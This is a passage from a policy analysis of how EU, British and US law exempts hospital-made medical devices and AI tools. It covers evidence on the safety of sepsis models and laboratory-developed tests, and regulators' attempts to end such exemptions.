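Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device requires third-party conformity assessment. A company's intensive-care score would normally meet both conditions. The hospital's score meets only the first, because Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts it from third-party assessment. MDCG (2025), a set of answers on how the device rules and the AI Act fit together, therefore lists in-house devices as not high-risk under Article 6(1).

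The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the definition of a safety component but keeps the test of third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that legislators rejected a proposal to move medical devices out of the part of the Act where its high-risk rules apply directly. Those rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a commentary the consultancy OpenRegulatory published after the amendment, also ties high-risk status to the involvement of a notified body.

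A waiver in device law therefore carries over into AI law. The hospital avoids the AI Act's detailed duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight, which leaves Annex I of the MDR. MDCG concedes that the device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. If the hospital loses its exemption and needs a notified body, the score becomes high-risk under the AI Act once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

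Some of the AI Act applies to the hospital anyway. The hospital may not use prohibited AI practices, and it must follow any relevant transparency rules and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. A system can also be high-risk by a second route, Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage. A score that only warns ward staff about a patient already in intensive care probably falls outside that entry. This would be much harder to argue if emergency doctors used the score to decide which patients to treat first. Under the amendment, a system covered by both routes should follow the conformity procedure in device law, but no such procedure exists for an in-house device, so it is uncertain what the hospital would have to do.

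### Great Britain and the United States

British law has a much shorter list. *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, which the British device regulator, the MHRA, updated in January 2026, gives two conditions. The hospital must use the device on the premises where it was made, or in the immediate vicinity, and must not transfer it to another legal entity, even as a loan or gift. Hardian Health gives the example of the Supra-Regional Assay Service, whose laboratories make and run highly specialised blood tests under the exemption but may not sell the tests or lease the technology to other laboratories.

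The exemption in the regulations covers only diagnostic devices. MHRA acknowledges that other devices, including software, have no statutory exemption, but it tells hospitals to treat them as exempt because this is long-standing practice. It expects hospitals to follow its leading practice guidelines and intends to introduce a proper legal basis later. A British hospital could therefore run the intensive-care score without showing that marketed products are inadequate or making the public declaration that the MDR requires. But this permission rests on guidance that MHRA could revise without new legislation. Northern Ireland applies the EU conditions instead.

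The British rule on where a device can be used is stricter than the EU's in one respect. MDCG accepts remote use of software within the same legal entity, while MHRA requires use on the hospital's premises or in their vicinity. Devices that patients take home don't qualify. MHRA is considering changes to the rules on home use and transfers between institutions.

The United States has had no comparable written list for software that hospitals build for themselves. The exemption for licensed practitioners described earlier requires no justification, technical file or published declaration. Under federal law, some decision-support software is not a device if it lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA long relied on enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. This meant that it chose not to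 apply rules it said it could apply.

This section calls an exemption conditional if the maker has to keep doing certain things to retain it, and unconditional if it depends only on who the maker is and where the device goes. The EU exemption is conditional. The American practitioner exemption is unconditional, and the British statutory exemption is close to it, since its two stated conditions only limit where the device may go. A hospital that never lets its test leave the building can meet them without writing anything down. The difference matters most when an inspector arrives or a patient is harmed, because only the conditional exemption requires the hospital to have a file explaining what it built and why.

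Other forms of supervision fill part of the gap. American clinical laboratories need federal certification, which covers areas including staff qualifications and quality control, and European laboratories may hold accreditation to ISO 15189. These schemes cover laboratory testing, not a risk score used on a ward. Hospital accreditation mainly assesses how the hospital organises care, so an accreditor could approve the hospital without examining the score's design. Malpractice liability does apply on the ward and gives the hospital a financial reason to be careful. But a claim comes only after an injury, and the patient or the patient's lawyer must first discover that the software contributed to it.

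## How exempt medical tools have performed

Conditions on an exemption protect patients only if hospitals know and meet them. The evidence on this comes mostly from a small inspection in Belgium, where the EU's conditions apply, and from large surveys in the United States, which has no comparable conditions.

### Whether hospitals know the rules and test their models

AFMPS picked eight hospitals at random across Flanders, Brussels and Wallonia for the inspection it reported in November 2023. Two were university hospitals, four were medium-sized or large, and two were smaller. Inspectors asked each hospital's IT managers whether the hospital wrote its own software, whether any of that software met the definition of a medical device, and if so, whether the hospital had taken Article 5(5) into account.

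Three of the eight hospitals wrote software, mostly for administration, billing, archiving or internal communication. Only one had written a medical device, the intensive-care module described earlier. The hospitals knew little or nothing about the legal conditions and had little expertise in working out whether a program is a device. The lack of expertise may be the more basic problem, since a hospital that doesn't recognise its software as a device has no reason to look up the conditions.

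The sample of eight hospitals is very small. One of them (12.5%) had a home-made software device, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of all Belgian hospitals with one runs from below 1% to about 53%. The count may also be too low, because a doctor who builds a risk score in a spreadsheet may never tell the IT department. The finding on awareness is more reliable because it describes the visited hospitals in general. By then the MDR had applied for two and a half years, although MDCG had published its guidance only that January.

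AFMPS did not report how accurate the module's predictions were, so its inspection provides evidence of ignorance of the law but little evidence about whether patients were in danger. AFMPS planned to include in-house software in future inspections, partly because the hospitals were interested in writing more of it.

The American evidence covers far more hospitals and includes whether they tested their models. Every year the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology, including predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) reports that they found 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, for example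 by checking whether a model raises more false alarms for one racial group than for another. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 54% of the surveyed hospitals using models had developed some themselves.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer federal data. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and half of those hospitals had models they had developed themselves. The table gives the shares of hospitals with predictive models that tested their models on local data.

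| Local testing | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models, for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models, for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models, after introduction | not asked | 58% |
| At least a few models, after introduction | not asked | 79% |

Nong's figures are close to the rows for "all or most models", so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only some models. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that 39% of hospitals tested nothing for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but the hospitals that tested were more thorough.

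*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same 2024 survey and found somewhat lower shares. About 47% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, while 33% did none of these three checks for most of their models.

In the 2024 federal data, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did so for bias. Only a few per cent answered that nobody had. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, so at a fair number of hospitals the person most likely to know had no record to consult. A technical file of the kind the MDR requires would at least show whether testing had been done.

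The survey asked about all of a hospital's models together, so none of these shares is specific to self-developed models. But Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with self-developed models were more likely to test locally. Fierce Healthcare quotes their explanation that building a model and evaluating one take similar technical skills. This gives some support to the idea that a maker understands its own tool. But the finding compares hospitals, so those that build models may mostly be testing the ones they buy.

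In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI had self-developed models (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Among hospitals with predictive AI, those in a multi-hospital system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have self-developed models, after adjusting for size, ownership and other characteristics. Chang and colleagues report that 76% of system hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals that build their own models may therefore be the main concern, but the published figures don't show them separately.

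"Self-developed" is also an imprecise label. Richwine and colleagues think it most likely means a hospital has modified a commercial product, for instance by writing prompts for it. The surveys cover whether a hospital evaluated its models, but not how the models performed or whether the hospital stopped using any that did poorly.

Still, most American hospitals do at least some testing even though no exemption conditions require it, while the Belgian hospitals were subject to such conditions and mostly didn't know about them. Good practice and legal compliance can each exist without the other. To find out whether exempt tools are safe, a regulator would have to look at the testing itself rather than ask whether the hospital has heard of Article 5(5).

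### Laboratory-developed tests

The record on laboratory-developed tests is longer and more disputed, because advocates used it in the American debate over whether the FDA should end its enforcement discretion. Most of these tests are chemical or genetic, so their record is much better evidence about letting makers skip outside review than about how software fails.

The most famous case is Theranos, which from 2013 sold blood tests to the public, largely through Walgreens pharmacies, and promised results using a few drops of blood from a finger. It did not sell its analyser, the Edison, and samples went to its own laboratories, so it could treat its tests as laboratory-developed. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA did not review such tests before patients relied on them. If Theranos had sold the Edison to hospitals, it would have needed the FDA's permission first.

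Theranos needed federal laboratory certification, but certification doesn't require approval of each test before use. The journalist John Carreyrou, whose reporting exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that an inspector visited in 2013 without seeing the room where the Edisons were. In late 2015, after his first articles, federal inspectors found deficiencies that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results, and in 2016 the government revoked its California laboratory's certificate. The company later agreed to refund about 176,000 customers in Arizona, who had bought roughly 1.5 million tests.

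The in-house route explains why nobody outside Theranos had to check its tests beforehand, but not why the tests were bad. Theranos also ran many of its tests on other firms' analysers, some of which it had altered to take smaller samples, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. A company willing to deceive investors might have deceived the FDA as well. The route also covered less than Theranos had assumed, since FDA inspectors concluded in 2015 that the small tube it used to collect and ship blood was itself an uncleared device. Theranos was a retail business, not a hospital laboratory serving its own patients, but in practice enforcement discretion let it keep the machine in-house and sell the results.

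After the government declared a COVID-19 emergency in February 2020, laboratories needed emergency authorisation for their own coronavirus tests, so they had to show the FDA validation data that it normally never saw. The FDA later reported that 82 of the first 125 laboratory applications for molecular tests had design or validation problems. This is better evidence than anecdotes because the FDA counted all 125 applications, including those without problems.

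The validation problems behind the 66% rate could be anything from too few patient samples to a test that missed infections, and positive samples were hard to get early in the pandemic. The FDA did not measure how many patients received wrong results. Laboratories corrected many of the faults during review, which supports having a review. But requiring authorisation also kept laboratories from testing patients in February 2020, when the government's own authorised test kits were faulty. The FDA relaxed the requirement on 29 February. This delayed testing by several weeks at a critical time, which the figure of 82 in 125 does not reflect because it counts only the tests with validation problems.

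The FDA had made its general case in a November 2015 report on twenty laboratory-developed tests that it said had harmed patients or might have. One was OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer whose false positives could have led women to have healthy ovaries removed. Another was a test for HER2, a protein that determines which breast-cancer patients should receive certain drugs. False negatives could have deprived women of an effective treatment.

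The Association for Molecular Pathology, whose members develop and run many such tests, replied a month later with *Facts FDA Ignored*, which went through the twenty cases. The association argued that the FDA often had no evidence of actual injury and that some of the tests had seen little or no clinical use. It also argued that FDA review would not have prevented several of the problems, because approved tests had them too or because the underlying science was not yet settled.

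Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The rebuttal is strongest on causation, because if an approved test would have made the same mistake, the exemption did not cause it. But the association could not rebut the narrower claim that a laboratory can start using a poorly supported test without any regulator seeing the evidence, since OvaSure reached the market that way. The FDA chose its cases for their faults, so we cannot tell from them how common such faults are.

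Annette Kim and colleagues directly compared in-house tests with FDA-approved kits in *JAMA Oncology* in 2018. They used results from proficiency testing, in which the College of American Pathologists sends laboratories samples with known answers and grades their responses. The samples carried mutations in BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, three cancer genes that doctors test to help choose drugs. Across 6,897 responses, both groups of laboratories got more than 97% right. Most of the laboratories using approved kits reported modifying the approved procedure, which in effect turned the kit into a laboratory-developed test.

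This is the fairest comparison in the set, because both groups tested the same samples, and it counts against the view that in-house tests are generally inferior. But it covers only three well-understood genes, and the laboratories had enrolled in a quality programme and knew which samples were tests. Proficiency testing also checks only whether a laboratory finds a mutation that is there. A laboratory could score 100% with a test that measures something with no proven connection to the disease, which was the FDA's complaint about several of its twenty cases.

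### Hospital-built AI

The best-measured AI tools built by hospitals predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early antibiotics can save lives. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that a team at the University of California San Diego developed and then introduced in the university's two emergency departments.

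Every hour, COMPOSER uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history to estimate the risk of sepsis over the next four hours. If the data look too unlike the cases it was trained on, it marks the patient as indeterminate instead of estimating the risk. When the risk passes a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the main reasons for it and decides whether to call a doctor. At this threshold, COMPOSER catches about 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier work about one alert in five was correct. Despite the false alarms, nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without responding, and each nurse received fewer than two a month on average.

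The team first ran the model silently while doctors reviewed its output, and adjusted it based on their reviews. After launch they tracked its inputs on a dashboard, checked its accuracy every two weeks and wrote down in advance how far performance could fall before they would retrain it. Performance had not fallen that far when they published. These steps cover much of what Article 5(5) requires of a European hospital, which suggests that the conditions are workable, at least for a large academic centre with a strong informatics department.

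The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality after launch was 9.5%. The researchers estimated that it would otherwise have been 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), based on earlier trends, season, case severity and other factors. The difference amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than expected among the 1,152 patients. Patients also received the recommended package of sepsis treatment in 53% of cases, against an expected 48%.

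The estimate of 22 lives saved depends heavily on a statistical model. Actual mortality before launch was 10.3%, so the raw fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction is reasonable, because the months after launch were mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but the model's data included only two earlier winters, both affected by COVID-19. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers did not randomise patients or have a comparison group from the same months, and they did not measure harm to people without sepsis, who might have received unnecessary antibiotics. The result is encouraging, and faster antibiotics after nurses called doctors could plausibly explain it, but a randomised trial could still show a much smaller effect.

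The tool has also changed since the study, so the mortality result belongs to an earlier version. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the addition of a language model that runs when COMPOSER's score is in an uncertain range. The model checks for 19 conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as pulmonary embolism.

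The other well-known sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), began as something close to an in-house tool and became a commercial product. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Bayesian Health, a Johns Hopkins spinout, now sells it. The hospital group Cleveland Clinic has invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*.

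CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* summarises the main outcome study, from 2022, which covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the TREWS alert. The study focused on 6,877 patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the others. It adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a prompt confirmation may also be a sign of a well-staffed shift or an easily recognised case, and either could improve survival regardless of the software. The 18% figure estimates the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS and does not compare hospitals with and without it.

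FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received Bayesian Health's application in March 2025 and cleared the device on 30 April 2026, almost fourteen months later. The clearance does not include a predetermined change control plan, which is a list of future changes, agreed with FDA, that the maker may make without a new application. The San Diego team wrote its own plan of that name for COMPOSER. The comparison suggests that a hospital avoids a long review by keeping its tool in-house, but that its patients go without the outside scrutiny.

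TREWS also illustrates a selection effect. A hospital-built tool that appears to work attracts investors and regulators and then stops being an in-house tool, so its success is weak evidence about the tools that remain in-house. Few sepsis tools have any evidence on patient outcomes. Of the 11 studies of emergency-department alerts in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured clinical results. One covered a deployed deep-learning alert and another covered TREWS. The third, a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% with usual care. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch has run reliably, with 99.3% uptime in a six-month pilot according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in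 Sepsis Management*, but Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet reported its effect on patients.

The best-documented failure in this area is a vendor's product, a sepsis model that Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, sold to hospitals across the country. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In other words, it had largely learned to detect that doctors already suspected sepsis. At one large hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. According to the commentary, TREWS has a better record partly because nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to design it, though the two tools differ in too many ways to isolate one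 cause.

The Epic model's weakness does not show that hospital-built models are safer than bought ones. Selling the model spread it widely, but also let outsiders test it. Researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the weakness by testing the model on their own patients, which they could do because their hospital had bought it. If one hospital had built the same model for itself, no other hospital would have had a copy to test or a reason to ask for one.

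At least one hospital-built model has clearly become worse in use. A model at the University of Pennsylvania's health system estimates which cancer patients are likely to die within six months, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them in time. Ravi Parikh and colleagues, who had helped to build it, found that during the COVID-19 pandemic it became about seven percentage points worse at identifying the patients who would die. Parikh told KFF Health News in 2025 that it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The failure is known because the model's makers, to their credit, checked for it and published what they found. It is unclear how many other hospitals had the same problem and never checked.

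Other studies suggest that such deterioration is common in clinical models, whoever builds them, and that the usual check can miss it. Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks sicker patients above healthier ones. A model can discriminate well but still be poorly calibrated. It is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 10% risk, about 10% deteriorate. *Validation is not enough*, published in July 2026, found that calibration tended to drift earlier and further than discrimination, which stayed acceptable for long periods. The drift was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* was more reassuring. Its three models kept their discrimination and remained clinically useful, but calibration shifted for delirium and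 sepsis, and alert rates rose for all three models at one of the two hospitals.

In the Belgian intensive-care unit, drift of this kind would leave the sickest patients at the top of the list while the low-risk class slowly filled with patients who did not belong there. Nurses who skip a check for that class would see no obvious sign of the change. Some hospitals do monitor for such drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Amsterdam UMC tracked its own blood-culture prediction model in real time, using statistical methods that factories use to spot a process going wrong. The MDR requires the Dutch hospital to review experience from clinical use, and this tracking is roughly what a serious attempt to meet that duty looks like for software.

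### The missing denominator

Measuring how often exempt tools harm patients requires counts of both the harms and the tools. For laboratory-developed tests, at least the number of tools has been estimated. When the FDA wrote its 2024 rule on these tests, its economists put the total at roughly 80,000 tests in about 1,200 laboratories. But nobody knows how many bad tests the FDA missed, so the tiny share that twenty bad cases would make up of 80,000 is no more informative than the cases themselves.

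Even the number of hospital-built AI tools is unknown. The American surveys count hospitals that have self-developed models, so a hospital with one model counts the same as a hospital with fifty. They also include billing and scheduling software, which usually isn't a medical device. MedTech Dive points out that the *Health Affairs* study does not show how many of the models were medical devices.

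Harms are even harder to count. If a sepsis score wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and the patient dies, the record shows a death from sepsis, which doctors would expect on such a ward anyway. Someone would have to compare many patients' scores with their outcomes to notice a pattern, and the people best placed to do that are those who built the score. A hospital with a commercial product can complain to the vendor and learn that others have complained too, but a hospital with its own tool has no other users to hear from, and national law may not require it to report incidents.

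Published results also probably make the tools look better than they are. The teams that built COMPOSER and TREWS evaluated the tools themselves, and a team whose model did not help patients has more reason to switch it off quietly than to publish a paper. Hospital-built AI could therefore have a very good safety record or a fairly poor one, even though little harm has been documented. The scarcity of documented harm does make a large, obvious disaster less likely, since doctors would probably notice if a ward tool were wrong most of the time, but it is weak evidence against moderate errors, such as Pennsylvania's seven points.

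Belgium collects declarations that could support a rough count of in-house devices. Its national rules require hospitals that make these devices to declare this to the agency, AFMPS, which has them publish their declarations through its web portal. One entry can cover several devices if they share a description, an intended purpose and a product code, so the number of entries would understate the number of devices. The larger gap is that hospitals unaware of the duty won't declare at all.

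## What happened when regulators tried to end exemptions

A regulator that knows little about a new kind of tool might exempt it for now and plan to tighten the rules if it proves dangerous. That plan works only if the regulator can still withdraw the exemption once institutions depend on it. American regulators have tried to withdraw exemptions for laboratory-developed tests and for hospitals' reuse of disposable devices, and the European Union has tried to do so for in-house devices in general.

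### Laboratory-developed tests

Congress gave the FDA its modern powers over medical devices in 1976, and the agency chose not to enforce them against most tests that laboratories made for their own use. In the legal commentary *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos explains that specialised staff at that time typically ran such tests by hand, in small volumes, within a single hospital laboratory. Over the following decades, companies began to run automated and genetic tests at scale and to market them nationally through central laboratories. Some described tests as laboratory-developed even when more than one laboratory had designed, made or used them. The FDA said it had never meant to exempt such tests.

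The FDA first suggested in 1992 that it might regulate these tests, but dropped the idea when laboratories objected. It claimed the authority again in 1996 and 1997 without using it. In 2014 it published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation over nine years. Two years later, the House Appropriations Committee directed the agency to suspend this work and help Congress write a law instead, and in January 2017 the FDA announced that it would not finalise the guidance.

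Congress did not pass a law either, though members repeatedly introduced two rival bills. The VALID Act would have created a separate system for regulating diagnostic tests, while the VITAL Act would have left laboratory-developed tests to the existing system of laboratory certification.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule on its own, stating that a diagnostic test is a device even if a laboratory makes it. The rule set a four-year schedule that began with incident reporting and ended with premarket review. The agency made large concessions to laboratories that already relied on the exemption. It planned to keep some enforcement discretion for tests already in use, if laboratories changed them only in limited ways, and for tests that a health system made to meet an unmet need among its own patients. These concessions were not binding, so laboratories could not be sure of keeping them.

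The FDA projected that the rule would cost a total of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades. It expected laboratories to spend more than $1 billion a year on compliance, and conceded that they might raise prices and develop fewer tests. MedTech Dive reported that laboratories argued the rule would slow the development of important tests and reduce patients' access to them, and that certification already provided enough oversight of their work. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*, the FDA received over 6,500 comments on the proposed rule, many of which disputed the agency's authority.

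The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the national companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued within weeks. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which had earlier rebutted the FDA's twenty cases of harm, sued separately in August. Hawrylchak's *Summary of Court Decision Nullifying FDA Regs for LDTs* describes how five more professional associations formed a coalition around the litigation.

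On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas set the rule aside nationwide. He reasoned that every term in the legal definition of a device, such as "instrument" or "machine", refers to a physical object, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform using such objects. A radiologist who reads an X-ray likewise uses a device but does not make one. The judge also reasoned that the 1988 law on laboratory certification would have been largely pointless if the FDA had already had power over the same tests. He rejected the FDA's arguments that the reagents and instruments in a test together form a device, and that the two laws serve different purposes because certification covers how well a laboratory performs a test while device law covers the test's design.

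The FDA's long restraint in enforcing the law also counted against it. The agency's reading implied that the entire laboratory sector had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by a policy the FDA could revoke, which Judge Jordan found implausible. The FDA said it had claimed the authority continuously since 1977, but the judge found no such claim before 1992.

Bad timing may have contributed to the defeat. Less than two months after the FDA published its rule, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old approach. If so, a rule finalised and defended in the 2010s could have survived.

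The government did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025. For most laboratory-developed tests, no federal rule now requires evidence that the result accurately identifies or predicts a disease (clinical validity). The FDA had tried to narrow an exemption that it considered optional, but under the court's ruling, the tests stay exempt unless Congress changes the law.

Papagiannopoulos suggests that the reasoning could also affect disputes over clinical software. An American hospital could argue that an intensive-care score it developed in-house is part of the care it provides. The argument seems weaker for software than for tests, because federal law excludes only some decision-support software from the definition of a device, which implies that other software can qualify as a device.

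### Hospitals that reused disposable devices

Manufacturers label many devices for single use, including some heart catheters and surgical drill bits. The label may mean that nobody can clean the device safely, or only that the manufacturer chose not to do the studies that the FDA requires for a reusable device. From at least the 1980s, American hospitals and private companies cleaned and sterilised some of these devices for use on other patients, a practice called reprocessing. In *Single-Use Medical Devices, Little Available Evidence of Harm From Reuse* (2000), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that commercial reprocessors charged about half the price of a new device, and that hospitals could reprocess some devices themselves for less than a tenth of the price of a new one.

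In August 2000 the FDA issued guidance that treated anyone who reprocessed a single-use device as its manufacturer, even a hospital that did so only for its own patients. Such a hospital would need the same level of premarket review as the original maker and would face FDA inspections. The agency gave hospitals time to comply because they were unlikely to know its rules. The American Hospital Association said most hospitals could not afford to comply even for the lowest-risk devices, according to Medtech Insight's *Single-Use Device Reuse Needs Greater Federal Oversight* (2000). In 2002 Congress strengthened the FDA's position with a law on reprocessed devices, under which the agency demanded extra data on cleaning, sterilisation and performance for 72 types of device.

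Most hospitals that reprocessed single-use devices themselves seem to have stopped. Before the guidance, people in the field believed that a sizeable minority of hospitals did so. GAO's *Reprocessed Single-Use Medical Devices* (2008) records that by July 2007 the FDA could identify only one hospital among the eleven American establishments reprocessing devices. Hospitals still used reprocessed devices, but they bought them from companies. In 2002 the FDA reported that about a quarter of hospitals used at least one type, and the reprocessing industry later estimated that three establishments did about 90% of the reprocessing.

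This is the clearest case of an exemption that regulators ended and did not restore, although there is little evidence about what caused the decline. The FDA's earlier records were too unreliable for GAO to trace the decline year by year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the guidance from that of the 2002 law. The FDA may also have missed hospitals that carried on without registering. But the change brought most of the known work under inspection. The FDA inspected ten of the eleven establishments between 2004 and 2007 and found problems that needed correcting at seven of them.

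It is much less clear that patients became safer. Between October 2003 and July 2006, the FDA received 434 incident reports that named a reprocessed device. On review, only 65 involved or might have involved one, and none of the 15 reports of deaths did. The 65 incidents were similar in type to those the FDA sees with new devices. GAO agreed that there was no sign of a raised risk, but a proper comparison would have required knowing how many devices were in use and how many times hospitals had reused each one. The FDA did not think such a study was worth the cost.

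These reports also come from a period when companies probably did most of the reprocessing, so they provide little evidence of how safely hospitals had done it before. GAO had warned in 2000 that the demonstrated risks were small and that the new rules might do little for public health. Nobody collected the data needed to check whether GAO was right.

### Conditions and delays in the European Union

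Legislators made the EU's exemption conditional in the 2017 regulations, then delayed the change. They postponed the start of the MDR by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In January 2022, four months before the IVDR took effect, they adopted an amendment that deferred its conditions for in-house tests, as the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page notes.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the conditions. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would remove the condition that no equivalent device is on the market, but only for diagnostic tests. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes this removal without limiting it to any type of device.

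| Condition | Diagnostic tests | Other medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | Transfer to another health institution allowed for a justified health reason | Same change |
| No equivalent on the market | Deleted | Kept, but the hospital may continue for up to 10 years after learning of an equivalent |
| Technical file | Only for the highest-risk tests, and only in laboratories without ISO 15189 accreditation | Shorter, but must still show that the device meets the safety requirements |
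| Making the device according to the file | Deleted | Deleted |

A Belgian hospital would therefore still have to justify its intensive-care score, but it could give the score to a second hospital for a justified health reason. If a company later sold an equally good product, both hospitals might keep using the in-house score for a decade. Under the last row of the table, a hospital that retrained a model would still need a file showing that the device is safe, but no separate rule would require the version on the ward to match that file.

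The Commission argues that the strict conditions should remain in principle, but that hospitals need less paperwork and patients need access to in-house devices where no alternative exists. It proposes dropping the no-equivalent condition for tests because of their importance in public health emergencies. Such emergencies are a good reason for a hospital laboratory to be ready to make a coronavirus test, but the change would also cover tests for inherited diseases, for which the argument is much weaker.

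BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical and research societies, welcomes the easier transfers. MedTech Europe (2026), the trade body for commercial makers, supports the wider effort to simplify the rules. The critics on record are mostly national governments. Several of them worry about the combined effect of the reform's simplifications, according to a June progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

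Transfers between hospitals raise a particular problem for software. The exemption would still exclude industrial-scale production, but a hospital can copy a risk score to many others with almost no production, and no outside body would have to assess it first. The proposal requires both hospitals to keep the device traceable. The recipient must also report incidents to the hospital that made it, which would let the makers learn from users elsewhere.

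The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. In June the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not agreed on a position and expected Parliament to vote in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament was due to vote in December. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

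### Why only one withdrawal held

Institutions relied on the exemption in all three cases, so reliance alone cannot explain the different results. How hard it was to adapt seems to matter more. A hospital that stopped reprocessing catheters could buy the same catheters new or from a commercial reprocessor. It lost some savings but could still treat the same patients. A laboratory that wanted to keep a test under the 2024 rule might have had to produce evidence that nobody had asked for when it designed the test. If it dropped the test instead, its patients might have had no substitute.

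Regulators' legal authority was also clearer in some cases than in others. A cleaned catheter is clearly a physical object, so hospitals could not easily claim that they were only providing a service, and Congress backed the FDA within two years. On laboratory tests, a congressional committee told the FDA to stop, and the judge later treated the agency's long inaction as evidence that it had never had the power to act. The EU's authority was not in doubt because legislators had written the conditions into the regulations, so opponents had less to gain from suing than from asking for delays and amendments.

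Laboratories were also better placed to resist than hospitals that reprocessed devices. Testing was the whole business of companies like Quest, and academic medical centres that made their own tests were on the same side, as Axios (2025) reported. Hospitals reprocessed devices to save money, and the original manufacturers lobbied against the practice because they wanted to sell new ones. The patients who might benefit from stricter rules are harder to organise. When the Commission invited comments on its reform of EU device law, 199 of the 427 valid submissions came from companies and one came from a consumer organisation.

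These obstacles tend to grow while a regulator waits. By 2024 the FDA faced tens of thousands of existing tests, and it offered to leave many of them largely alone. If it had acted when most tests were simple and local, it would have had fewer tests to review and fewer national companies to fight, but also less evidence that the tests needed regulating.

### The case that exemptions met a real need

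Supporters can reasonably say that the exemptions survived because they were useful. Laboratories developed tests for mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and such tests are now standard care. Companies have less reason to pay for approval of a test that few patients need, and strict rules can make this worse. The Commission acknowledges that the cost of moving to the 2017 regulations led manufacturers to discontinue some devices for small groups of patients. Hospitals might have to make their own devices for those patients.

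The reprocessing case also fits this explanation. Reprocessing saved hospitals money but gave patients no benefit that they could not get from a new device, so there was less reason to protect it.

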